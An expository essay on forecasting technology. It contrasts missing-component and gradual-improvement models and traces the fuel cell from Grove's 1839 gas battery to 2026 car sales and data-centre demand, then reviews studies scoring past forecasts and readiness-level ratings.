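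A jump can equal many years of earlier progress just because that progress was slow. Before the late 1980s, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had risen by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material, yttrium barium copper oxide, raised the record by nearly 60 degrees, which would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate. It also produced a faster trend, with the record then rising by 5.7 degrees a year.

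The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher extends. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. If they were growing hyperbolically, as the sizes of British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

### How the two models combine

Optical fibre had a missing component, but AI Impacts found no jump in telecommunications equal to even ten years of earlier progress. The capacity of each line multiplied by the distance it could cover rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015. Total capacity across the Atlantic also rose smoothly from 1956 to 2018, although new cables changed from copper to fibre during the 1980s. Copper had kept improving while fibre was held back, and fibre took over at about the level copper would have reached on the existing trend.

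A smooth curve for an industry can therefore come from a series of component changes. Two improvements a year that each cut cost by 7% would lower it by about 13% a year, as happened with lithium-ion cells, and annual data would not show the separate steps. Sony, for example, changed its anode material twice while prices fell along a fairly regular curve. The number of components on a computer chip has also grown roughly exponentially for decades. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves, which rise quickly and then flatten as a technology matures, can also fit this growth. A series of overlapping S-curves can look like a single exponential.

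A smooth improvement curve is evidence that replacement components have arrived in time so far, often because several groups were working on different ones, but it doesn't show that the next replacement exists. The risk that progress stalls is greater when everybody depends on the same component and nobody has an alternative.

A new component can also start a period of gradual improvement. Price data for lithium-ion cells begin in 1991, when the first ones went on sale, and the market grew more than tenfold in the first year. Forecasters first had to ask whether anyone could make a safe cell that lasted, and after the launch, how soon the price would fall far enough for each use. Cameras adopted the cells first and cars much later, so the missing component had arrived for cameras while cars still depended on the battery getting gradually cheaper.

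### How the choice of measure matters

Aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend, in 1956. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the record speed for carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the Atlantic record until they had the range to cross. The record therefore jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually.

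The battery calculation for the early electric car shows the same effect. Under its assumptions, a battery that delivers 24 watt-hours per kilogram to the wheels cannot take the car 200 miles, however large it is. At 30 watt-hours per kilogram, a four-tonne battery can. At 60, the battery weighs about 570 kilograms. A plot of energy per kilogram would show steady improvement through this range, but a plot of the battery weight needed for 200 miles would show the car going from impossible to practical.

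Narrow measures seem to have the most jumps. In the AI Impacts survey, trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends in measures closer to a product's overall purpose averaged 0.3. The groups are small, and some of the feature trends go back thousands of years, which leaves more time for jumps. Even so, before looking at the curve, a forecaster should choose the measure that users will base their decision on.

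Gradual improvement can look faster or slower depending on what is measured. The best lithium-ion cells stored about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and more than 700 in 2018. When Ziegler and Trancik included this energy density as well as price, the learning rate rose from 20% to 27%. The higher rate is more relevant to phones, where space is scarce, than to storage sites, where it is not.

### Telling the models apart during the wait

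The most useful test is whether money can buy a working version now. If it can, gradual improvement is the better model. Fibre to the home passed this test in the late 1970s, when Japan's Hi-OVIS project showed that it worked but cost too much. But in 1965 nobody could have sent a telephone call through ten kilometres of unbroken glass fibre, however much they spent, and in 1985 nobody could buy a bright blue LED at any price.

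Growing sales to specialised buyers are also evidence for the gradual model, but only if those buyers need the same kind of performance as the main market. Endoscope sales, for example, were not evidence of progress towards telephone fibre. A forecaster should check whether each new group of customers needs performance closer to what the main market needs than the last group did.

A steady fall in cost supports a forecast only if the trend can reach the required threshold before it hits a physical limit. Lead–acid batteries could have become much cheaper without giving an electric car enough range for touring. If the trend levels off short of the threshold, the technology needs a different component, even if the current one has improved every year so far.

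Another sign is how much the whole technology improves when its other parts do. Better lasers barely lengthened fiber-optic links when the glass in the fiber was cloudy, which pointed to a missing component. In lithium-ion cells, better cathodes, thinner foils and larger factories all lowered the cost, as the gradual model predicts.

Wright's law cannot be used for a technology nobody has produced, because it forecasts cost from cumulative production, which is zero. The technology may still be improving. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies can improve quickly before production grows much. Glass fibre, for example, became clear enough for telephone calls before any telephone company had put it into regular service. In such cases the forecaster has to plot laboratory results against time and compare them with the target figure. The hindcasting tests offer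 little guidance on how far to trust such a trend, and a flat trend is hard to interpret. Gallium nitride, for example, made little progress in the late 1970s partly because most laboratories had stopped working on it.

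## Check the rest of the system: the fuel cell

A component can reach its target while the technology still fails to sell, because users also need things that the component's makers do not supply. The hydrogen fuel cell, which combines hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity and water, supplied power on the spacecraft that took astronauts to the Moon. One American fuel cell company took in more than $1 billion in each of the second and third quarters of 2026. Yet Toyota sold only 212 Mirai fuel cell cars in the United States in the first nine months of that year, according to *Toyota Mirai нового модельного года* (Сечнев, 2026).

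### How a fuel cell works

The type of fuel cell in cars has two electrodes with a thin plastic membrane between them. Hydrogen enters at the anode, where a platinum catalyst splits it into protons and electrons:

H₂ → 2H⁺ + 2e⁻

The membrane lets the protons through but not the electrons, which have to go round through the motor. At the cathode both meet oxygen from the air, again on platinum:

½O₂ + 2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂O

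A battery runs down when it has used up the chemicals inside it, but a fuel cell keeps producing electricity as long as it is supplied with gas.

Two grams of hydrogen give off 286 kilojoules of heat when they burn to form liquid water. Under the laws of thermodynamics, a fuel cell at room temperature can turn at most 237 of those kilojoules into electricity, so its ideal efficiency is 237/286, or 83%. Dividing the 237 kilojoules by the total charge of the electrons the hydrogen releases gives the ideal voltage, 1.23 volts.

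Real cells give only 0.6 to 0.7 volts at full power, an efficiency of 40–47% on the same basis. Driving the reactions uses some of the voltage, mostly at the cathode, where oxygen reacts slowly. Resistance in the membrane and other parts also reduces the voltage. At high currents, it drops further because the gases cannot reach the catalyst quickly enough. For a given voltage loss at the catalyst, the current is proportional to the catalyst's working surface area, so a useful cell needs a large working surface.

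### Grove's gas battery

Christian Schönbein, a German chemist, described a current from hydrogen and oxygen in a letter from Basel dated December 1838. William Grove, a Welsh lawyer and scientist, reported a similar result in a postscript dated January 1839. Grove had dipped the lower ends of two platinum strips in acid and enclosed their upper ends in separate tubes, one of hydrogen and one of oxygen. A steady current flowed between the strips. Wallace's history *Fuel Cells* (2019) treats the two discoveries as independent.

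Grove hoped to connect enough of these cells to split water with the electricity they produced as they formed it. He returned to the idea in 1842, and that October he sent Michael Faraday a sketch of the finished device in a letter that appears in the Royal Institution's *The first fuel cell*. In *On a Gaseous Voltaic Battery*, Grove explained that the main difficulty had been to get "anything like a notable surface of action", because the reaction could happen only along the line where gas, liquid and platinum met.

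He first thought of surrounding the platinum with a spongy form of the metal, which would draw up a thin film of liquid and expose it to the gas. He still believed this was the best method but found it troublesome, so he used an electric current to deposit a rough layer of platinum on the foil instead. Fifty pairs of tubes produced a shock that five people holding hands could feel and a spark visible in daylight.

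Grove needed at least 26 cells to split water. Two ideal cells would supply 2.46 volts, twice the theoretical minimum. If splitting water took about 2 volts in practice, each of Grove's cells was supplying less than a tenth of a volt under load.

Grove also checked that the gases were producing the current. Filling all the tubes with air produced no current, and swapping the hydrogen and oxygen reversed its direction. Schönbein suspected that ozone, which forms when electricity splits water, played a main part. Grove therefore made his gases chemically instead, and the current was the same.

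He had identified the limiting component, and modern cells use finely divided platinum for the reason he gave. But he was mainly interested in what the device revealed about chemical forces. Wallace quotes him as having "never thought of the gas battery as a practical means of generating voltaic power".

### Electricity straight from coal

DoITPoMS's *History of the technology*, a university teaching page, says that nobody tried to use Grove's idea until 1889. Wallace mentions several earlier attempts but says none produced a practical device. In 1889 the chemists Ludwig Mond and Carl Langer soaked an earthenware panel in sulphuric acid to hold the acid in place, and fed the cell with gas made from coal. *Hydrogen Fuel Cells History* (2012), a blog and so a weak source, gives their output as 6 amps per square foot at 0.73 volts.

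That voltage is as good as a modern cell's at full power, but the current was tiny. Each square foot produced 4.4 watts, so an 80-kilowatt car would have needed about 18,000 square feet of cell. With modern membrane cells, for which 0.7 watts per square centimetre is a reasonable figure, the same car would need about 120 square feet. Mond and Langer then accidentally discovered a way to purify nickel, which became the basis of a large industry, and they stopped working on fuel cells. Charles Alder Wright and Charles Thompson built a similar cell at about the same time and concluded that the equipment for large currents would be too big and expensive.

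In 1894 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald gave engineers a reason to keep working on fuel cells, which could in principle get more work from coal than steam engines did. Steam engines wasted most of the energy in coal, and part of that waste was unavoidable. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*₁ and rejects it at *T*₂ can convert at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of it into work. For steam at 200 °C and surroundings at 30 °C, the limit is 36%. A fuel cell does not run on a temperature difference, so this limit does not apply. The ideal efficiency of a cell that oxidizes carbon to carbon dioxide is about 100%.

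Ostwald's physics was right, but the saving was worth little. Wallace cites an 1890s editorial's calculation that coal was so cheap that even perfect conversion would lower the price of electricity by less than 10%. In 1896 the American engineer William Jacques announced a carbon battery that was 82% efficient, but he had measured only the cell. Critics pointed out that he had left out the energy for the furnace and the air pump, which a power station would also have had to pay for, and they put the true figure at 8%.

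### Bacon's cell

Francis Bacon, an English engineer, began working on the fuel cell in 1932. He started with platinum and sulphuric acid, as Grove had, but soon changed to nickel electrodes in potassium hydroxide, an alkali. Oxygen reacts more easily in an alkali, and high temperature and pressure speed up the reaction further, so Bacon could do without platinum.

The hot alkali corroded the cell, and the boundary between gas and liquid was hard to hold in place. If the liquid flooded the pores of an electrode, gas could not get in, and if gas blew through, the two gases mixed. After the war, Bacon's team at Cambridge saw a sample of porous nickel whose origins were covered by the Official Secrets Act. They used the material to make electrodes with large pores on the gas side and small ones on the liquid side. Liquid clings more strongly in small pores, so the gas pushed it out of the large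 pores but not the small ones. The team also treated the oxygen electrode with lithium hydroxide to protect it from corrosion.

In 1959 Bacon's team demonstrated a battery of 40 cells that produced 5 kilowatts at 60% efficiency and could run a welding machine. Some accounts wrongly date this battery to 1932, which makes the development look 27 years shorter than it was. Also in 1959, the American manufacturer Allis-Chalmers showed a tractor powered by 1,008 cells, based on Bacon's work, that together produced 15 kilowatts.

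Bacon had first proposed the cell for submarines, where damaged batteries could release dangerous amounts of hydrogen. A working cell came too late for this use, because the US Navy had decided by 1960 that nuclear reactors were better.

### Why spacecraft could pay

Wallace reports that NASA's planners thought batteries would be too heavy for a trip to the Moon. A rough calculation supports them. A spacecraft that uses one kilowatt for 14 days needs 336 kilowatt-hours. Batteries that store 100 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh more than three tonnes. At 50% efficiency, a fuel cell would need about 150 kilograms of hydrogen and oxygen, plus the weight of the tanks and the cell. It would also produce about 150 litres of drinking water for the crew.

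NASA chose a new membrane fuel cell from General Electric (GE) for Gemini, its programme of flights in Earth orbit. At GE, Thomas Grubb had introduced the plastic membrane in 1955, and Leonard Niedrach had worked out how to deposit platinum on it in 1958. GE's first model leaked oxygen through the membrane and had contamination problems, so the first four flights used batteries. An improved model performed poorly on Gemini 5 but adequately on six later flights.

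NASA did not want to risk more delays, so it chose an alkaline cell for Apollo. Pratt & Whitney built the cell under licence from Bacon. Updated alkaline cells later flew on all 135 space shuttle missions.

Fuel cells had fewer requirements to meet in spacecraft than in cars. The longest Gemini mission lasted two weeks, or 336 hours, while a car's fuel cell has to last about 5,000 hours. Spacecraft already carried hydrogen and oxygen or could load them at the launch site, so nobody had to build filling stations. Pure oxygen also suited the alkaline cell, because the carbon dioxide in ordinary air reacts with the electrolyte and can clog the electrodes. NASA also had no cheaper alternative. Wallace argues that this market was still too small to pay for the research that would have made fuel cells cheap.

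General Motors tried the fuel cell on the road in 1966. Its Electrovan could go 120 miles and reach 70 miles an hour, but the cells and tanks filled the back, leaving room for two people. The company built only one because it was expensive.

### Platinum, cost and life in a car

Interest in fuel-cell cars revived in the 1990s, this time with GE's type of cell. It is compact, starts quickly, and has an acidic membrane that tolerates the carbon dioxide in air. But the acid makes platinum hard to avoid.

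Ballard Power Systems, a Canadian fuel cell maker, reported an experimental catalyst that cut platinum from 1.0 to 0.7 milligrams per square centimetre of cell without losing performance. If each square centimetre gives 0.7 watts, platinum use falls from 1.4 to 1.0 grams per kilowatt, or from 114 to 80 grams in an 80-kilowatt car. At an assumed $50 a gram, 80 grams cost $4,000. The US Department of Energy aimed for 0.125 grams per kilowatt by 2020, which would lower the cost to $500. Petrol cars also need platinum, in the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust, and Wallace notes that this demand raised the price for fuel cell makers.

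The department's target for the complete fuel cell system was $40 per kilowatt by 2020. In 2013 it estimated that an 80-kilowatt system would cost $67 per kilowatt if a factory made 100,000 a year, and $55 at 500,000 a year. Nobody has paid those prices, because nobody has made fuel cells for cars in such numbers. Toyota sold 1,702 fuel cell cars worldwide in the first 11 months of 2024, about a sixtieth of the smaller production volume. The estimates suggest that the design is not inherently too expensive, but its cost would fall that low only after large sales.

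The durability target was 5,000 hours, or about 150,000 miles of driving. By around 2010, cells were lasting about 2,500 hours. The membrane has to stay damp to conduct protons. If it dries out, it can crack and let the gases meet, and if too much water collects, the electrodes flood. This balance is much harder to hold in a car that keeps speeding up, slowing down and switching off than in a machine that runs steadily. Toyota is still working on this. *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?* (Heptinstall, 2026) reports that the company is keeping the Mirai on sale despite poor demand partly to collect data from real driving for use in commercial products.

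The fuel cell in today's cars therefore works well enough to power them, but no one has shown that it can be made at the cost mass sales would need. This gap is much smaller than the one Mond and Langer faced, and it does not look large enough to explain sales of a few hundred cars.

### Making, storing and selling hydrogen

Storage is the least serious of the remaining problems. The Mirai carries 5.6 kilograms of hydrogen in three tanks and has an official range of 647 kilometres (402 miles). That hydrogen has about as much energy as 21 litres of petrol but takes up roughly 140 litres, even at 700 times atmospheric pressure. The tanks are bulky and expensive, but the car goes as far as many petrol cars.

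Supplying the fuel is harder. Most hydrogen comes from natural gas and steam, a process that also produces carbon dioxide and traces of carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide poisons the platinum catalyst unless the producer removes it. In the 1990s carmakers tried putting the hydrogen-making equipment in the car so that drivers could fill up with methanol. Wallace says the by-products damaged the catalyst and undermined the claim that the car did not pollute.

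Hydrogen can also come from water and clean electricity, but then energy is lost both in splitting the water and in the fuel cell. Splitting water takes about 1.9 volts in practice, and the fuel cell produces about 0.7, so only 37% of the electricity is recovered. Compressing and transporting the gas reduces this to about a third, while a lithium-ion battery delivers around 90% of the electricity put into it. A hydrogen car therefore needs between two and three times as much electricity as a battery car to go the same distance. Better catalysts would narrow this gap but cannot close it at useful currents.

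Drivers also need somewhere to fill up. Сечнев counts 37 public stations left on the US mainland, all in California, down from about twice as many a year earlier. Some often have no hydrogen to sell. Owners have sued Toyota over the difficulty of using their cars. Toyota now includes a $15,000 fuel card with a car that costs $53,170.

Stations close because they have too few customers. A Mirai that covers 12,000 miles a year uses about 170 kilograms of hydrogen, less than half a kilogram a day. The 212 cars that Toyota sold in nine months would use under 100 kilograms a day in total, a fifth of what a single 500-kilogram-a-day station can supply. More stations would help sell cars, but somebody would have to run them at a loss for years first. Electric cars had an easier start because their owners could charge at home before there was a public network.

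### Promised dates and actual sales

By 2002 the large carmakers were testing prototypes, and Wallace records that they promised affordable models in showrooms by 2004. Toyota and Honda leased a few cars from December 2002. Toyota's Mirai went on sale in Japan in December 2014, ten years after the promised date, and only about 5,300 had sold worldwide by the end of 2017. All carmakers combined had sold 31,225 fuel cell cars by the end of 2020.

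The American government meanwhile cut its funding for the technology, and one official said the technology needed "four miracles" to reach the market. In the O-ring model, if each miracle had an even chance of happening, the technology would have a one in 16 chance of success.

Several companies have stopped making fuel cell cars, at least for a time. Daimler had phased out its programme by 2017, citing cheaper batteries and the longer range of battery cars. Honda ended production of its Clarity in 2021, then released a fuel cell version of its CR-V in 2024, for lease only and in very small numbers. Sechnev now calls the Mirai the last hydrogen car in the United States.

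Toyota and Hyundai are continuing with fuel cell vehicles. Hyundai has sold a total of 50,262 in South Korea (Linders, 2026, *Hyundai Leads the Charge in Hydrogen Vehicle Sales in South Korea*), but Mehrotra (2026, *Hyundai isn’t giving up on hydrogen cars*) does not expect a hydrogen car for American drivers soon. Toyota plans to sell a hydrogen version of its Hilux pickup in Europe in 2028, though the station network it would depend on has added only one station in three years (Popa, 2026, *Toyota's hydrogen pickup beats its electric one on every number*).

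Toyota is also investing in heavier vehicles. In July 2026 it agreed to take a one-third stake in Cellcentric, a fuel cell venture of Daimler Truck and Volvo Group (Vimal, 2026, *Toyota takes one-third stake in fuel cell JV Cellcentric*). Trucks need long range and quick refuelling, and they can share depots. For now, though, the market is moving towards battery trucks. Worldwide fuel cell truck sales fell 55% to about 530 in the first half of 2026, while battery truck sales reached 158,000, according to BloombergNEF figures reported in *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge* (Bergenson, 2026).

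### Is it the cell, the fuel or the battery?

The cell, the hydrogen supply and competition from batteries could each explain poor sales of fuel-cell cars, and it is impossible to separate these causes by studying cars alone. Forklifts and buses help because they use much the same kind of cell under different conditions.

A warehouse that buys fuel cell forklifts installs its own hydrogen supply, and every forklift returns to it. The driver can refuel in about three minutes and then work a whole shift, and the cell does not weaken in a refrigerated warehouse. About 50,000 of these forklifts were in use in 2024, most of them in the United States. That is a small share of the market, since buyers took 1.2 million battery forklifts in 2021 alone, and government money paid for some of the early fuel cell forklifts. But fuel cell forklifts still far outnumber fuel cell cars on American roads,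 which is evidence that the cell itself is usable.

Hydrogen buses also return to a depot, so a shortage of public stations cannot hold them back in the same way. Their purchase price has fallen close to that of diesel buses, but their running costs remained much higher, and depots gave them access to hydrogen without lowering its price. Battery buses were good enough, and cheaper both to buy and to run. By 2025 most European cities with hydrogen bus programmes had cancelled them or stopped buying.

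On this evidence, better cells alone would not make the car succeed, and the test from the O-ring model supports that conclusion. If the Mirai's fuel cell were free and lasted for ever, the car would be cheaper, but its owner would still have only 37 stations to choose from and would still pay for two to three times as much electricity if the hydrogen came from water. If cheap hydrogen were instead sold at every petrol station, drivers who cannot charge at home might prefer the Mirai even with its present cell. Batteries would still be hard to beat for everyone else, since they have kept improving while few hydrogen stations were built.

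### Data centres

Power companies spent decades trying to use fuel cells in buildings and power stations, and they too ran into obstacles outside the cell. Consolidated Edison built a 4.8-megawatt plant in New York, but neighbours worried about its underground fuel tanks. According to Wallace, the inspections took so long that the cells reached the end of their life before the plant could open, and the company demolished it. Later, turbines burning cheap natural gas and ever cheaper solar panels took much of the remaining market.

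Demand has since changed abruptly. Bloom Energy, a Californian company, makes solid oxide fuel cells, which use a ceramic instead of a membrane. Oxygen ions travel through the ceramic to the fuel at 800 to 1,000 °C, and at that temperature the cell can run on natural gas and does not need platinum. The cell warms up slowly, which would be a nuisance in a car but matters little in a machine that runs day and night.

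Bloom Energy (2026) reported revenue of $1.065 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 166% on the year before, with a net profit of $196 million. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $1.24 billion, and the company raised its forecast for the year to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). Demand from AI data centres is driving this growth.

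They are buying speed, because AI companies want to open data centres faster than electricity companies can connect them to the grid. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, told analysts in October that the company had delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in under two months, as 董静 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. Sridhar also quoted the head of Nvidia as saying that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data centre $10 billion in revenue. Both men's companies sell to data centres, so the figure may be too high. If it is right, getting power three months sooner brings in $10,000 of revenue per kilowatt. By comparison, the Department of Energy's target for the total cost of a car's fuel cell was $40 per kilowatt.

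There are reasons for caution about Bloom. By the end of June it had lost $3.7 billion over its lifetime. Nearly half of its first-quarter revenue came from related parties, although almost none did in the second quarter. In the third quarter the business used $181 million more cash than it brought in, while expanding its factories. Demand could also weaken if AI companies built less or if grid connections became quicker. Fuel cells also looked close to wide use in the 1890s, the 1960s and around 2000. Sales are large this time, unlike in those earlier periods, but they are recent and depend heavily on one kind of customer.

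### The same component in different systems

The fuel cell's record makes more sense with a separate row for each use, because asking only whether the cell is ready makes the record look inconsistent.

| Use | Fuel | Who provides the fuel | Main rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spacecraft, from 1965 | Hydrogen and pure oxygen | The space agency | Batteries, later solar panels | Success, in a tiny market |
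| Forklifts | Hydrogen | The warehouse | Batteries | About 50,000 in use in 2024 |
| City buses | Hydrogen | The bus depot | Diesel and batteries | Most European programmes stopped by 2025 |
| Cars | Hydrogen | Public filling stations | Petrol and batteries | 212 Mirais sold in the US in nine months of 2026 |
| AI data centres | Mostly natural gas | Existing pipelines | The grid and gas turbines | One maker's quarterly revenue passed $1 billion in mid-2026 |

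Bloom avoided the hydrogen problem by selling a different type of cell, which runs on a fuel its customers could already get, to buyers who would pay a great deal to avoid waiting. Its success is weak evidence that fuel cell cars will succeed, because ceramic cells start too slowly for most drivers and data centres' spending does not pay for hydrogen filling stations. A forecaster who counted all fuel cell sales together would see a boom in 2026 and might wrongly expect car sales to follow.

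Before forecasting a use, it helps to list everything the user will need besides the component, and who will pay for each item and when. For a fuel cell in a data centre, the pipeline is already there and the customer pays for the rest. A hydrogen car needs a network of stations that loses money until there are many cars, and drivers have little reason to buy the cars until the network exists. Governments can pay for stations in the meantime, as California has, but they have to keep paying until there are enough cars. Battery cars improve during the wait, so fewer drivers may want to switch to hydrogen by the time the stations are ready.

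## Check the record of past forecasts

Carmakers were wrong when they promised affordable fuel cell cars by 2004, and Kao and Hockham were right in 1966 about how clear glass could get. Forecasters can look foolish or brilliant depending on which examples someone picks. A fairer test scores every forecast on a list made in advance. Several researchers have done this for technology in general, but none looked separately at forecasts that name a missing component, so their evidence about those forecasts is indirect.

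### Rosenberg's case against foresight

Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that people often fail to foresee an invention's uses even after it works. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for research on the laser, recalled that Bell Laboratories' patent department at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre cable, which opened in 1988 and used lasers, carried 40,000.

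Rosenberg argues that the lawyers could not have seen the laser's value to telephony without some idea of what optical fibre would become. Inventions also tend to start out crude. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences called gas turbines for aircraft impractical because it thought they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed just over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Weight per horsepower was a sensible measure, but the committee's figure was nearly 40 times too high.

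Other people did foresee the laser's use in communications. Bell's own Ivan Kaminow suggested sending laser light through fibres in the early 1960s. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. The list included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps using "satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and the use of lasers for measuring, cutting and welding, among other things. Judges later rated both among the four best forecasts on the list. "Light pipes" could have meant the hollow tubes that Bell was still testing, so Kahn and Wiener may have been right about the service but not the component.

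Rosenberg calls the evidence anecdotal and says it deliberately features some of the century's most important inventions, so it shows that foresight can fail badly, but not how often. People have also correctly named the missing component but misjudged when it would arrive. The engineers of 1900 who said the electric car needed a better battery were right, but that battery took about a century to arrive.

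### Why a useful component can look worthless

A model by Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, shows how a component's value can depend on what else is available. They treat a product as a set of different components, which an inventor can make only with the whole set in hand. If the inventor has *n* of the *N* components that exist, chosen at random, the chance of being able to make a given product with *s* components is about

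(*n*/*N*)^*s*

An inventor with half of all components has about a one in a thousand chance of having all those needed for a given ten-component product, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The chance rises to 35% if the inventor has 90% of all components.

If the inventor already has one of the ten components, and each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of being available, the chance that all nine are available is one in 512. If each has a 90% chance, it is 39%. That increase raises the expected value of the same component about 200-fold.

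Fink and colleagues tested the model on 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only about 1% of the recipes. Cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801, so cayenne is more useful in a full kitchen. But cayenne recipes need 10.6 ingredients on average, compared with 7.2 for cocoa, so the smaller kitchen can make about 86 cocoa recipes and only about 40 with cayenne. The usefulness rankings changed even more in data on software products and the tools used to build them.

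Real engineers do better than random selection because they often know which part they lack and look for it. They can also buy parts already assembled. If the ten components come as five ready-made pairs and the inventor has half of all pairs, the chance of making the product rises from one in 1,024 to one in 32. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) finds that such modules help up to a point, but that joining too many parts reduces the number of possible products.

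Like the O-ring model, this one is a reason to infer little from a lack of interest in a component while other components are missing.

### How often technology forecasts come true

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score Kahn and Wiener's list on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating fell in the top two grades, which were for innovations that had happened. Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. If that was their expected success rate, they were badly overconfident.

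About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing and communications equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. His explanation fits the tests of cost curves, in which established trends also usually continued. The judges rated the forecast of human hibernation, which had no such trend to extend, among the worst.

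A stricter test is whether an event happened near the forecast date. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, the event had to happen between roughly 1990 and 2010. Kahn and Wiener got 12 of 32 forecasts right by this rule. Across all the documents in the study, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

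Mullins found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as ten-year ones, but the scoring rule allows an error of only three years on a ten-year forecast and ten years on a 33-year one. The study also found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one RAND study published in 1964, so the low figure may reflect that study more than expert forecasts in general. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) also found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones but, unlike Mullins, found longer-range forecasts less accurate.

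The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Ten senior US Army scientists judged the accuracy of 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Statements about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

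| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Experts judged that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye | Technology, more than ten years ahead | Date within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, ten or more years ahead | Date within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, for 2020 | A tested, marketed or trial system existed anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

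Much of the spread in success rates probably comes from how success is defined. Kott and Perconti did not require wide use, and a technology that arrived ten years early still counted. By that standard, the fuel cell car counts as a success. The choice of documents matters too, since Fye and Mullins used the same rule and got very different rates.

All four studies also leave out technologies that the forecasters did not predict, so a list of forecasts could score 76% and still omit the most important invention of its period. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it did not foresee as from one that never arrives.

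### Rating components from 1 to 9

Engineers planning a large project have to forecast, because they must decide which unfinished technologies to rely on. Many American agencies use a procedure called technology readiness assessment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, describes it in its *TRA Guide* (2020). Assessors first pick out the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. Assessors then rate each critical technology by the most demanding test it has passed.

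At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles. A component that works in a laboratory is at level 4, and a prototype that works in realistic conditions is at level 6. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in actual use. GAO advises developers to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before they start designing a product around the technology.

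GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies in commercial and military projects. The Comanche helicopter programme began with critical technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its schedule grew by 120%. An anti-armour weapon that started at levels 2 and 3 ran 62% over schedule. A Hughes satellite that began with its new solar array at level 6 had no delay, and neither did a Jaguar car with new controls at level 8. GAO cautions that changes in funding and scope also hurt the helicopter programme.

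Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, looked for the same pattern in 28 NASA programmes. They averaged the ratings of each programme's components, giving more weight to costlier ones, and rounded the result down.

| Average readiness at the start | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
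| 8 | 7% |

On these figures, a programme planned for five years would take nearly nine if it started at level 4. Results varied widely, and at least one programme at every level finished almost on time. The sample had only about six programmes per level. Each had a final duration, so the sample presumably leaves out programmes that NASA cancelled, which may well have had the least mature technology. Halfway through the schedule for the US Army's Future Combat Systems, 42 of the 44 critical technologies were still immature. The Army spent $12 billion on the programme, which ended in 2011.

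A readiness level records what a component has already done but doesn't measure how hard the next step is. Researchers made working laboratory devices from both gallium nitride and zinc selenide around 1990, but only gallium nitride led to a lasting product. GAO mentions separate scales for the difficulty of the remaining work, though not every agency uses them. Experts estimate that readiness ratings go out of date within one to six months. People who want funding also have a reason to rate their own technology generously.

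### A public list of missing components

Chip makers published a shared plan, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in the late 1990s. It listed the targets that each part of the manufacturing process would have to meet in each future year. A red cell in its tables meant that nobody knew a manufacturable way to meet the target. Engineers called a column of these cells the red brick wall.

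One need was a new insulator inside the transistor. The usual layer of silicon dioxide had become so thin, about five atoms, that current leaked through it. In the early 2000s the roadmap called for a replacement by about the middle of the decade, and Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007. The forecast for the insulation between a chip's wires was less accurate. Around 2000 the roadmap projected that materials with a dielectric constant (a measure of how much they slow signals) of less than 2 would be in use within several years. Such materials are full of tiny pores and proved too weak, so makers stayed at about 2.5 and the roadmap's targets were relaxed.

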